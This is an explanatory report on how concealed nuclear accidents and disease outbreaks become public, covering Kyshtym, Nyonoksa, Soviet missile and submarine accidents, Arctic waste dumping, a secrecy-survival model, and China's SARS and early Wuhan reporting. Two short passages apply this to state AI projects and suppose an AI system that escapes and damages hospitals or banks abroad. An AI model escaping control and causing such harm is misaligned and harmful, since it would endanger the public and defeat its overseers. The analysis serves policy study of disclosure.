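The 1957 Kyshtym explosion happened at Mayak, the complex that researchers suspect was the source of the 2017 ruthenium release. The explosion released about 2,700 terabecquerels of ruthenium-106, along with other isotopes, while Masson and colleagues put the 2017 release at 250 terabecquerels. The laboratory in Milan raised a public alarm in 2017, but no laboratory abroad did so in 1957.

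Geography was part of the reason. The worst contamination settled in a strip more than 100 kilometres long, deep inside the Soviet Union. The authorities evacuated over 10,000 people, but no foreign country had to protect its own population. Fewer instruments also existed to detect whatever travelled further, because European countries only began to build up their national monitoring networks in the early 1960s. The 2017 readings suggest that today's laboratories would probably notice an accident of Kyshtym's size, although how far fallout travels also depends on its chemistry and the weather.

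### What detection depends on

For outsiders to detect a hidden accident, some trace of it has to cross the border, and instruments have to be running when it arrives. Almost nobody installs instruments for this purpose. Forsmark's gate monitors were meant to catch leaks from Forsmark, and the defence institute's filters were meant to catch nuclear tests. Sweden also had 25 permanent radiation gauges from the era of bomb fallout. Some had shown rising levels on 27 April 1986, the day before the alarm, but the authorities began to collect their data systematically only after the news from Forsmark. Checking the gauges sooner might have alerted Sweden a day earlier.

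Analysts have to recognise what they find. The Swedes identified a reactor accident in less than an hour because so many of the isotopes were familiar. When ruthenium appeared on its own, analysts took almost three years to narrow its source down to a type of fuel.

Finally, whoever holds the readings must be free to publish them. Scientists in the Ring of Five exchange theirs directly. The CTBTO sends its data to member states, and outside researchers must sign a confidentiality agreement to see them. After Nyonoksa, the organisation's head, Lassina Zerbo, nevertheless publicised the silent stations and the simulated cloud on Twitter. Russia accused the organisation of meddling. The South China Morning Post reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called sharing station data "entirely voluntary". He had some legal basis, because the test-ban treaty had not entered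 into force and the network was operating provisionally.

### What states have promised to report

Governments agreed after Chernobyl that they should not have to rely on detection. In September 1986 they adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, including Russia, China and the United States, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

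Under the Centre for International Law's reproduction of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state must notify the IAEA and any countries that may be affected "forthwith", giving the nature, time and location of the accident. It must then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. This duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for safety in another state, and the state where the accident happened makes the first judgement about that. A government could argue that the duty doesn't cover an accident like Kyshtym, whose fallout landed within the country. If Mayak did release the ruthenium in 2017, Russia could have made a similar argument by pointing to the harmless levels abroad.

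The Convention's list of covered facilities and activities includes fuel plants, waste sites and "any nuclear reactor wherever located", but not nuclear weapons. States "may notify" others of accidents outside the list.

The Nyonoksa accident showed that a state's duty to report can depend on how the accident is described. When the IAEA made contact, Russia replied that the Convention did not apply because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. That reading is doubtful if the missile contained a reactor, since the clause on reactors makes no exception for military ones. Russia had a better argument if the device was an isotope power source, as Rosatom maintained, because the Convention covers isotopes used in medicine, industry, research and spacecraft, and a cruise missile fits none of these categories. Russia could also argue that the release posed no danger abroad.

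The Convention gives the IAEA no power to inspect the site if a state stays silent. Other parties can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. A state may also supply information in confidence, so it can comply fully and still leave the foreign public uninformed.

### Outbreaks and false alarms

Outsiders look for hidden epidemics through reports of sick people, because an epidemic leaves no isotopes on an air filter. ProMED, an email service that infectious-disease specialists set up in 1994, circulates reports from doctors, readers and local media after moderators review them. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which Canada's government started a few years later, uses software to scan news in several languages and analysts to judge what it finds. Both can pass on a warning without confirmation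 from the affected country's health ministry. A local news story about crowded wards or a run on medicines may be enough to prompt questions.

These services depend on somebody inside the country who can talk. They also get far more false alarms than a radiation laboratory does. Ruthenium-106 is normally absent from the air, so any detection is worth investigating, but hospitals see pneumonia every day. Suppose that one rumour in a hundred concerns a dangerous new outbreak, and that analysts flag 90% of the real ones and only 5% of the rest. About 15% of the flagged rumours would then be real. Analysts could reduce false alarms by flagging fewer rumours, but they would miss more of the real outbreaks. A government that wants to hide an outbreak can exploit this doubt by dismissing an accurate report as one more rumour, and outsiders may need patient samples or doctors' testimony to prove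 otherwise.

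## Do rival governments speak up when they find out?

Intelligence agencies can learn of a hidden accident from spies, emigrants and satellites, but their governments may keep the news to themselves. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a report of the Kyshtym explosion within eight months. Almost twenty years passed before a citizens' group got the CIA to release any of its files on the explosion.

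### The explosion at Mayak

The Mayak plant extracted plutonium for Soviet bombs from spent reactor fuel. The liquid waste was radioactive enough to heat itself, so the plant kept it in cooled steel tanks underground. In 1957 the cooling failed on a tank that held 70 to 80 tons of waste, and nobody repaired it. The liquid evaporated and left a residue of nitrates and acetates, which exploded on 29 September with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT.

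The explosion released about 740 petabecquerels (20 million curies) of radioactivity. About 90% of it fell near the tank, and the rest rose in a cloud that drifted more than 300 kilometres north-east.

The authorities began to evacuate villages about a week later without telling people why. Roughly 1,100 residents of four villages left within 17 days. Most of the others stayed on contaminated land for eight months or more, and the last left almost two years after the explosion. A Chelyabinsk newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights. The leadership in Moscow knew more because the minister responsible, Efim Slavsky, reported the accident to the party's Central Committee and blamed two of the plant's managers.

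### How the story came out

Western newspapers printed vague reports of a Soviet nuclear accident in April 1958, and a Viennese paper published some details the next year. Few people took notice until November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist exiled in London, described the accident in New Scientist. He wrote that buried reactor waste had overheated and erupted like a volcano, and that hundreds of people had died. He had assumed that Western experts already knew. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Medvedev Exposes the Kyshtym Explosion* reproduces his article, which was mainly about Soviet scientists' opposition to party policy.

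Sir John Hill, the head of Britain's atomic energy authority, called the story "rubbish" and "a figment of the imagination". But Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, wrote to newspapers that he had driven through the area in 1960. A road sign told drivers not to stop for the next 20 miles, and on both sides he saw only "chimneys of destroyed homes", according to Time's *A Mysterious Wasteland*. His letter supported Medvedev's claim that a large area had lost its population, but he could not tell from the road what had caused it.

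Better evidence came from Soviet scientific journals. Ecologists had published studies of strontium-90, a long-lived radioactive isotope, in lakes, soil, plants and animals without explaining how it got there. Medvedev realised that the contaminated areas were far too large for a deliberate experiment, and that the species and climate pointed to the Urals. John Trabalka, Dean Eyman and Stanley Auerbach of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government research centre, did a similar analysis. They concluded in *Analysis of the 1957–1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Science, 1980) that reprocessed nuclear waste had escaped into the air and that the authorities had resettled the people of a substantial area.

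Their work raised the question of how much the American government already knew. When members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked Auerbach whether he had seen intelligence on the accident, he said the question was very difficult to address, but that it would not change what he was about to tell them, according to the NRC transcript.

Other official bodies remained sceptical. In a 1982 report, Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, judged that a series of minor incidents, exaggerated by rumour and made worse by careless practices, was more likely than one great disaster. Soviet files later showed that Medvedev was much closer to the truth, according to Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019). Hansard (1986), the record of Parliament, shows that in July 1986, less than three months after Chernobyl, the British authority was still calling Kyshtym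 an "alleged accident" and had done no specific research on it.

Soviet officials told an American nuclear safety delegation in 1978 that they knew nothing about the 1957 explosion, according to a memorandum in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. The Soviet government admitted the explosion in June 1989, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reported. Medvedev's article, the first credible public report, appeared about 19 years after the explosion, and the official admission came almost 32 years after it.

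### What the CIA knew

In 1977 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an American group critical of nuclear power, requested the CIA's files under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency sent 14 items, three of them press reports, and withheld another 15.

The earliest intelligence report among them dates from 23 May 1958. Soviet visitors and employees at the Brussels World's Fair had independently said that people throughout the Soviet Union knew of an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province and generally believed that scores of people had died. In March 1959 an informant described food shops closing in Kamensk-Uralsky and public anger at leading citizens who wore radiation counters that others could not get. That August the CIA heard that contaminated soil had forced the authorities to resettle several communities. By February 1961 it had an account of burned villages, radiation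 checks on food at the Chelyabinsk market, and an explosion at a nuclear plant near Kyshtym.

The agency therefore knew by early 1961 roughly where the accident had happened and that it had driven people from their homes. It was much less sure of the date and cause. Different informants dated an explosion to 1956, 1957, 1958, 1960 and 1961, and the one who mentioned Kyshtym could not say whether it was nuclear or chemical. Of the released reports, the earliest to attribute the accident to an explosion in stored waste is from March 1977, after Medvedev's article. Three months earlier, CIA analysts had looked for a waste site near Blagoveshchensk, the town Medvedev had named, which is far to the west of Mayak, and found none.

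Rabl claims in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (2012) that informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA "a clear picture" by 1960. The withheld documents, which include an April 1961 paper from the agency's Office of Scientific Intelligence, may contain more than the released ones. But a secret CIA memorandum, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), makes Rabl's claim hard to believe. In it, the same office told the CIA's director that a massive explosion in a waste store was "a scientifically incredible event". The office had no obvious reason to mislead its own director, so it probably still misunderstood the accident 21 years later.

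### Why the CIA kept quiet

Weak evidence explains part of the silence. An agency that had five conflicting dates for the accident and didn't know its cause could not have published a convincing account, but it could have confirmed that a serious accident had happened. In January 1978 the Department of Energy told a congressional committee chairman that it had known of the accident for some time before the CIA's reports came out.

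Protecting sources may also have been a reason to say nothing. Informants had travelled in the area or had friends there, so a detailed report might have identified them. The CIA cited a legal exemption covering intelligence sources and methods for all 15 documents it withheld. But this exemption also covers the names and duties of agency staff, and the reason for withholding a document in 1977 may not be the reason for saying nothing in 1959.

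The most damaging explanation is that the CIA was protecting the American nuclear industry. In November 1977, Critical Mass accused the agency of keeping the accident secret for nearly two decades, as NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported. Rabl goes further, saying the agency wanted to avoid questions about the industry and about Hanford, a plutonium plant in Washington State that also stored liquid waste in tanks.

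The 1978 memorandum gives this idea some support. It advised against publishing an unclassified account because the country was in an "intense debate" over nuclear power and waste storage, and the CIA might be drawn into it. But this worry was about the agency's own position, and the decision came two decades after the accident. A panel had suggested publishing the account to correct exaggerated stories. Since the CIA did not believe that a waste tank had exploded, its account would probably have reassured the public about American waste, and an agency intent on helping the industry would have had a reason to release it.

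None of the released papers records a decision in the late 1950s to suppress the news, so the claim that the CIA deliberately shielded the industry in those years remains conjecture. Much of the silence may have been routine, because raw intelligence reports are normally secret and somebody has to make a case for publishing them.

### The submarine K-129

The American motive for silence is much clearer in the case of K-129, a Soviet submarine that sank in the North Pacific in March 1968 with 98 men and several nuclear missiles on board. The Soviet navy searched for it but failed to find it, and did not announce the loss. The United States located the wreck from underwater sound recordings, and one of its submarines photographed it later that year, nearly five kilometres down.

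Washington told neither Moscow nor the public, because the CIA wanted to raise the submarine and study its missiles and code equipment. In 1974 the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship supposedly built for deep-sea mining, lifted part of the wreck, but much of it broke away and fell back to the seabed. American newspapers first reported the operation in early 1975, almost seven years after the submarine sank, although some editors had held back the story at the CIA's request.

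Even then, neither government wanted to discuss it. The CIA's director, William Colby, advised President Gerald Ford not to confirm the story, because an official statement would pressure Soviet leaders to respond. He was thinking of 1960, when the United States admitted to flying U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory and a quarrel followed. The Soviet government protested privately but said little in public.

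### The disclosure dilemma

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, examines why governments hold back intelligence about other states. A government that accuses a rival needs evidence to be believed. But the evidence may reveal a spy, an intercepted radio link or the quality of a satellite's camera, and the rival can then close off that source. An accusation without evidence protects the source but is easy to dismiss. The US claim that the Sverdlovsk anthrax came from a military laboratory met years of doubt.

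They propose an international body that can receive intelligence in confidence, check it and act on it. They studied intelligence that governments had given to the IAEA about secret nuclear weapons programmes, and found that governments shared more after the agency improved its protection of secrets. Those programmes break international rules. In 1957, by contrast, no treaty obliged the Soviet Union to report an accident, so even an IAEA that protected secrets well would have had no violation to investigate.

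In *Secret Wars* (2018), Carson gives a different reason for silence, which he calls tacit collusion. Two rivals may both hide something because publicity would push them into a conflict that neither wants. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. The Americans knew, partly because they heard Russian on the radio, but they kept it quiet. If the American public had found out, it might have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union.

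Colby's advice after the K-129 story broke follows the same reasoning. That reasoning fits Kyshtym poorly, because news of an accident deep inside the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a war. Collusion also requires each side to have some idea of what the other knows, and no released document suggests that Moscow knew what the CIA had heard. The CIA's silence suited the Soviet government, but that isn't evidence of an understanding between them.

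### When governments do speak

Taken together, the theory and the two American cases suggest that a government is more likely to reveal a rival's accident when:

- the accident has killed or endangered its own citizens;
- it can offer evidence without losing a valuable source, or thinks the loss is worth it;
- it has no plan to exploit the accident in secret;
- publicity would not raise awkward questions about a similar programme at home;
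- publicity is unlikely to drag it into a dangerous confrontation.

The downing of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 is a hard test of the second condition. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down the airliner, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board, more than 60 of them American. The United States accused the Soviet Union the same day. Within a week it had played recordings of the Soviet pilots' radio messages at the United Nations, which revealed how well Japan and the United States could listen in. The Soviet Union then admitted shooting down the plane. The American government plainly thought the political gain outweighed the harm to its intelligence gathering. In its hurry it also made mistakes, and it later had to correct its transcript to show that the pilot had reported firing cannon bursts before the missiles.

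Iran's accidental shooting-down of a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran on 8 January 2020 comes closer to a concealed accident. Iran at first blamed a technical fault. The next day, Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau said that Canadian and allied intelligence indicated an Iranian missile had hit the plane, perhaps by mistake. On 11 January, Iran admitted shooting it down by mistake. Canada had lost 55 citizens among the 176 dead, and it had no similar programme to protect and nothing to gain by waiting. Videos of the crash were also circulating, so Canada's accusation did not rest on secret sources alone.

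Governments have sometimes spoken up when none of their own citizens had died. Four days after the 2019 explosion at Nyonoksa, President Trump wrote on Twitter that the United States was learning much from the failed Russian missile. That October, an American diplomat told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the sea. In September 2024, an American defence official told reporters that a new Chinese nuclear-powered submarine had sunk beside its pier near Wuhan a few months earlier. China did not confirm the sinking.

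In these two cases the United States had little to lose by disclosing the accidents. Both embarrassed a rival, and there was no U.S. salvage operation to protect. Russia had already acknowledged an explosion, and independent analysts had identified the likely missile. A private analyst had also noticed unusual activity at the Chinese shipyard in commercial satellite images. Public evidence like this barely existed in 1958, so a government today can more often confirm an accident without revealing how its spies found out.

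The quick disclosures and the long silences fit the conditions, but six well-known cases are too few to test each condition separately. Governments also choose which successes to publicise, and some accidents they have kept quiet about may still be secret.

An accident inside a rival's AI project would probably meet few of the conditions. Spies would most likely learn of it by breaking into the project's computers or recruiting its staff, and they would want to keep that access. Their government might hope to copy the model, much as the CIA hoped to raise K-129. If its own developers were training similar systems, an announcement could also bring demands to stop that work. Critics say the CIA kept quiet about Kyshtym for a similar reason. An AI system that escaped and damaged hospitals or banks abroad would be more like the airliner cases, because the victims' government would have its own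 evidence and a public demanding answers.

A government could also warn its rival privately, for instance through the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in 2026. That might be enough to get a dangerous system shut down, especially if the rival's own leaders had not heard of the problem. But the public and all other governments would still not know about it.

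## Did Soviet accidents become known only because the regime changed?

Western intelligence agencies held rough accounts of several Soviet accidents for decades, and foreigners published the outlines of several before Moscow confirmed them. The Soviet government began admitting the accidents while the Communist Party was still in power. Moscow confirmed most of them between 1989 and 1993, around the time Communist rule ended. That timing suggests that the accidents would have stayed secret if the Soviet Union had survived, but the foreign publications and the admissions made under Communist rule are evidence against this.

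News of Soviet accidents came out in four ways. Émigrés described from abroad what they knew. Soviet journalists reported on accidents under glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness. After 1991, the new Russian government admitted to accidents, and the Soviet successor states opened some of their archives.

### The Nedelin explosion

On 24 October 1960 a new intercontinental missile, the R-16, stood fully fuelled at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet rocket forces, wanted to launch it before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November, so crews were working around it when they should have been in bunkers. An electrical fault fired the second-stage engine, which ruptured the first stage beneath it. The explosion killed Nedelin and dozens of others. The next day the state news agency, TASS, announced that he had died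 in an air crash, and officials advised other victims' families to say the same about their relatives.

Nobody abroad challenged that story for about six weeks. On 8 December an Italian news agency, Continentale, reported that Nedelin and 100 others had died in a missile explosion. The CIA was collecting its own evidence. According to The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion*, one informant described an order for 60 or 70 aluminium caskets. An American satellite had also photographed the damaged launch pad in November.

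In 1965 the Guardian published an account of the 1960 missile explosion by Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who had spied for the West. He claimed that 300 people had died and that the missile had a nuclear engine, according to the Washington Post's *Soviet Secret Weapon Killed 300 in '60 Blast* (1965). In a top-secret review, the CIA then accepted that the explosion had happened, rejected the claim about the nuclear engine and correctly identified the missile. Zhores Medvedev, the émigré who exposed the Kyshtym accident, published further details in 1976.

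The Soviet press did not report the explosion until April 1989, when the weekly magazine *Ogoniok* published an account. The first public report had appeared about six weeks after the explosion, but Soviet acknowledgement took more than 28 years. Later in 1989 the government put the number of dead at 54, but a state commission in 1994 counted 78, and other estimates run from 60 to 150. The death toll in the Italian report was about as close to the commission's total as the government's first figure was.

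### Submarine accidents

In July 1961 the reactor of the submarine K-19 lost its coolant. Radiation killed many of the crew, and the survivors had to swear to keep the accident secret. Western specialists heard only rumours until the newspaper Pravda confirmed the deaths in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Gorbachev said the secrecy ended in 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize*.

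Outsiders knew more about some of the later accidents. In May 1986, days after the Chernobyl disaster, *Meltdown at Sea* (Kaplan, 1986) reported at least 12 major nuclear accidents in the Soviet fleet, based on released US Navy and CIA papers. One was a reactor meltdown on the icebreaker *Lenin* in 1966 or 1967. The papers contained almost nothing about where the meltdown happened or how it affected the environment.

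Kaplan did not describe the accident at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, nine months earlier. On 10 August 1985 workers were opening the reactor of the submarine K-431 when a nuclear chain reaction started and the reactor exploded. Ten people died at once and about 290 received high doses of radiation, according to *Chazhma Bay, Russia*, an account by anti-nuclear campaigners. It says the authorities kept the accident secret until 1993. But people outside the navy evidently knew of it sooner. WISE, an anti-nuclear news service, reported that in October 1992 hundreds of residents of a nearby town greeted a Greenpeace ship that had sailed into the bay.

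Gorbachev was already in power when the Chazhma accident happened, but he handled another submarine accident very differently fourteen months later. On 3 October 1986 a missile tube exploded on the K-219, which was carrying about 30 nuclear warheads north of Bermuda. The Soviet government told the United States the same day. When the submarine sank three days later, Gorbachev proposed informing the Americans, the IAEA and TASS. The National Security Archive (2016) describes this as the first immediate public report the Soviet Union had made after such an accident. It attributes the change to the lessons of Chernobyl and a coming summit between Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan.

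The location probably mattered too. The US Navy had spotted Soviet submarines without power in the Atlantic in 1978 and 1982, as Kaplan reported, so Moscow could hardly expect to hide the K-219 accident. The Chazhma accident, by contrast, happened inside a secret naval base, and Gorbachev did not reveal it even after Chernobyl. The K-219 case shows that the Soviet government could disclose an accident promptly without a change of regime, at least when it had little chance of keeping the accident secret.

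### Radioactive waste in the Arctic

The Soviet fleet had dumped radioactive waste in Arctic waters since the early 1960s. In 1989, the year Moscow acknowledged the Nedelin and Kyshtym explosions, it told the other members of the London Convention, a treaty on dumping at sea, that it "has not dumped, is not dumping and does not plan to dump" such waste. The statement was false, as *Soviets sank nuclear reactors in shallow seas* (Schoon, 1993) later reported. Under glasnost, Moscow may have acknowledged the explosions first because they were about three decades old, while the dumping was still going on and broke international rules.

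Outsiders had evidence of the dumping by then. The Norwegian military had photographed a Soviet ship dumping, and Bellona, a Norwegian environmental foundation, had begun its own investigation in 1989. WISE's *Waste, weapons and reactors* (1991) reports that Bellona had made some of its findings public by May 1991. Bellona reported that Soviet officials still denied the dumping again that year.

In September 1991 Andrei Zolotkov, a member of the Soviet parliament, contradicted them at a Greenpeace conference in Moscow. He had obtained documents showing that ships from Murmansk had dumped civilian and military waste for over two decades. WISE's *Soviet sea dumping in violation on international law* (1991) called this the first official confirmation. The waste included the damaged core of the Lenin's reactor, so his documents supplied part of what Kaplan's American papers had lacked. The Soviet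 Union still existed, but the party had lost control of it after the failed coup the previous month.

Zolotkov presented documents on the dumping in 1991, but they did not settle the matter. The IAEA Bulletin (1998) says that "rumours" of the dumping surfaced in 1992. That autumn, Russia kept both Greenpeace and a Russian-Norwegian government expedition away from the dump sites.

That October President Boris Yeltsin set up a commission of inquiry under his environmental adviser, Alexei Yablokov. The commission gathered and declassified records from many Soviet ministries and published its report in 1993. It found that the Soviet Union had dumped 16 reactors at five sites in and around the Kara Sea, six of them still containing spent fuel. The report also described the Chazhma Bay accident. Two years later the US Office of Technology Assessment wrote in *Contamination from Nuclear Wastes in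 the Arctic and North Pacific* that nobody had disputed the findings, apart from the amount of radioactivity and some precise locations.

The Yablokov report confirmed what Bellona and Zolotkov had said. Schoon reported that it also admitted the Russian navy was still discharging liquid waste. *Russians admit dumping nuclear reactors at sea* (Nelson, 1993) reported that the navy would also have to keep dumping submarine reactors and fuel because it lacked the technology to dispose of them safely.

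Yeltsin's government had reasons to be candid that its predecessor lacked. It could blame the Soviet Union for most of the dumping, and it needed foreign help with the waste. Bellona's *Germany wants independence from Russian nuclear fuel, using Rosatom as a bridge* credits the report with starting a period of environmental openness that brought Russia more than $3 billion in aid. A government that had caused the accidents itself and needed no aid would have had less to gain from disclosure.

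### What the archives added

Archives showed what officials had known and how they had made decisions. The Politburo's discussion of the K-219, for example, did not appear in English until 2016. In 1992 Yeltsin's government released many party papers for a court case over his ban on the Communist Party. That year he also acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

Ukraine's security service inherited the files of the Ukrainian KGB, including early warnings about construction at Chernobyl. A 2015 law gave the public broad access to such files, and the service released another set on Chernobyl in 2021. In one report from 1987, the KGB described secretly replacing soil and water samples that a French journalist had collected near the plant. Before the archives opened, an outsider who tested those samples could not have known they were fake.

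The break-up of the Soviet Union therefore put part of the record under another government, which had less reason to protect the Soviet nuclear industry. A change of leader in Moscow could not have done that. Ukrainian writers were still debating the KGB's warnings in 2026, forty years after the Chernobyl disaster.

### Secrecy in Russia after 1993

Russia's 1993 law on state secrets forbids officials to classify information about emergencies and disasters that endanger people's health, and officials who classify it anyway can be punished. The constitution adopted later that year also makes officials liable for concealing threats to life and health.

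In practice, this gave Alexander Nikitin only limited protection. Nikitin, a former naval officer, helped Bellona write a report on nuclear hazards in Russia's Northern Fleet, including submarine accidents. The security service arrested him in February 1996 and accused him of treason. He spent ten months in jail, and a court did not acquit him until December 1999. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2000, but anyone thinking of publishing similar information had seen that they might be jailed and prosecuted for years.

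Access to the archives also narrowed. In 2014 a Russian government commission extended the secrecy of many Soviet security-service documents by 30 years, until 2044. In 2023 prosecutors declared Bellona an "undesirable" organisation, which made it a crime to take part in the group's work in Russia.

The 1993 law, which bans classifying health emergencies, was in force in 2019, when Russia said very little about the weapon behind the Nyonoksa explosion. The law doesn't oblige officials to explain a secret weapon, and it is of little use if they maintain that nobody is in danger.

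### How long might the secrets have lasted?

The physicist David Robert Grimes built a simple model of how long a secret survives. In Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, each person who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If N people know, the chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one leaks is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N, which Grimes uses as the average number of leaks per year. The chance of exposure within t years is then:

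L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

He estimated p from three American scandals: mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it came out. The surveillance case gave the lowest estimate, 4.09 in a million, and the FBI case gave the highest, 245 in a million. The table applies both estimates to groups of different sizes.

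| People who know | Even odds of exposure, lowest p | Even odds of exposure, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 170 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 17 years | 9 months |
| 100,000 | 2 years | 8 months |

Three days after the original paper was published, a reader's comment, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), pointed out an error in its formula. When the number of people who knew a secret was shrinking, the formula could make the total chance of exposure fall over time, which is impossible because a secret can't become unexposed. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by adding up the changing risk over the years. The correction doesn't affect the table, which assumes that the number of people stays constant.

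A more serious problem is that all three scandals came out. Successfully kept secrets cannot enter the sample, so the estimates of p may be too high. Grimes acknowledged this but thought he had compensated by using generous figures for the number of people who knew. For instance, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, although far fewer would have known about the surveillance. Hagen is unconvinced, and argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that it is hard to know how many conspiracies succeed.

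The three scandals also happened in a country where insiders could go to a free press. Grimes assumes that one leak ends a secret, but in the Soviet Union it often did not. His formula allows at most one leak a year on average, so the Nedelin explosion would have had no more than a 12% chance of leaking within 45 days, however many people knew. The news reached an Italian agency within that time, but the air-crash story remained the official version for another 28 years.

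The model also assumes that the risk is constant and that leaks are independent. The Kyshtym, Nedelin, K-19 and Chazhma accidents happened over 28 years, but Soviet or Russian sources confirmed them all in a period of about four years. A constant risk would be unlikely to produce such a cluster, while a political change that made many secrets safer to tell at once would explain it. Glasnost began that change, and the collapse of the Soviet state carried it further. It is impossible to say how much more glasnost alone would have revealed, because the state lasted less than three years after the admissions of 1989.

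For a state-run AI project known to 1,000 people, the model's estimates range from three years to 170. Even three years could be too long if AI advances as quickly as some forecasters expect, and that estimate assumes that an insider's leak would reach the public and be believable.

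## How did China report outbreaks, from SARS to Wuhan?

Most Soviet admissions came decades late, as Communist rule was weakening or after it had ended. China's government corrected its account of the SARS epidemic within five months, while the Communist Party was firmly in power. The government then rebuilt its disease-reporting system, and a new virus in Wuhan tested it sixteen years later.

### SARS, 2002–03

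The first known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002. Under rules from 1996, an outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry, or a body it had authorised, announced it. A doctor or journalist who disclosed it earlier risked prosecution. Secrecy also slowed officials. In late January 2003, investigators sent the provincial health bureau a top-secret report on the disease, which reportedly lay unopened for three days because nobody with the authority to read it was available.

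On 10 February someone used ProMED, the email service for outbreak reports, to ask about rumours of deaths in Guangzhou, the provincial capital. The next day Guangdong officials announced 305 cases and five deaths, and said the outbreak was under control.

The disease soon reached Beijing. In early April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that the city had had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, had heard from colleagues that one army hospital was treating about 60. He wrote to two television stations, which did not broadcast his letter, but Time magazine published his figures. On 20 April the government dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official count rose from 37 cases to 339. The earlier count was too low partly because military hospitals did not report to the civilian health authorities.

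### The new reporting rules

Before SARS, hospitals' disease reports passed up through county, city and provincial offices. From 2004, hospitals could enter cases in an online system that the national Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) in Beijing could read directly. The system was meant to bypass officials who might delay or soften a warning.

The international rules changed too. In 2002 the International Health Regulations (IHR), a treaty administered by the World Health Organization (WHO), covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China's silence about SARS did not breach them. WHO's members rewrote the treaty in 2005, and the new version took effect in 2007. A government must now assess an urgent outbreak within 48 hours. It must notify WHO within 24 hours of finding that the outbreak may be an international emergency, which means that it meets at least two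 of four conditions:

- it has a serious impact on public health;
- it is unusual or unexpected;
- it carries a significant risk of spreading to other countries;
- it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

SARS automatically qualifies for notification to WHO. After notifying WHO, the government must keep sending it "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information. WHO can also ask the government about reports from other sources, and the government then has 24 hours to reply.

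A government has 24 hours to notify WHO, but that period starts only when it has finished its own assessment, so officials who are slow or timid in making the assessment delay everything after it. WHO also has no power to enforce the rules or to investigate an outbreak inside a country without that country's cooperation.

### The first reports from Wuhan

Doctors in Wuhan noticed the new disease quickly. On 27 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a respiratory specialist, reported that three members of one family had the same unexplained pneumonia, which she suspected was infectious. The same day a private laboratory, Vision Medicals, assembled most of the genome of a new coronavirus that resembled the SARS virus. The laboratory shared its data with Wuhan officials, according to *China Confronts COVID-19* (Kang, 2021), a collection of Associated Press investigations based on internal documents, recordings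 and interviews.

On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the pneumonia, and each leaked online within about ten minutes. Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, circulated a laboratory report that identified SARS in a patient. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, shared the report with former classmates. The virus was not SARS, but it was closely related. On 1 January police announced that they had dealt with eight people for "spreading rumors", and national media repeated the warning. Two days later Li had to sign a police reprimand for making a "false statement". A hospital official ordered Ai not to discuss the cases, even with her husband. These details come from the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology for the US Congress.

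WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December by three routes, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021). Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about it, ProMED carried a translated Chinese news report, and WHO's office in China saw a public bulletin that the Wuhan health commission had posted that afternoon. None of these was a notification from the Chinese government. The Congressional Research Service judges that China may therefore have failed in its duty to notify WHO.

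Whether China also missed the deadline for replying depends on when WHO made its formal request. The Congressional Research Service dates the request to 1 January. The panel dates it to 3 January, in a chronology that Singh, McNab and colleagues later published in The Lancet. China gave WHO its first information, which covered 44 cases, on 3 January.

The table compares what health officials and scientists knew in the following weeks with what the public heard.

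| Date | Inside the health system | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Wuhan alerts Beijing, which sends experts | Wuhan announces 27 cases |
| 2–5 January | Three state laboratories decode the full genome | Wuhan reports 59 cases and no clear evidence of spread between people |
| 6 January | China CDC raises its emergency level | Wuhan stops issuing updates for five days |
| 8–9 January | Laboratories still lack permission to publish the genome | The Wall Street Journal, then state media, report a new coronavirus |
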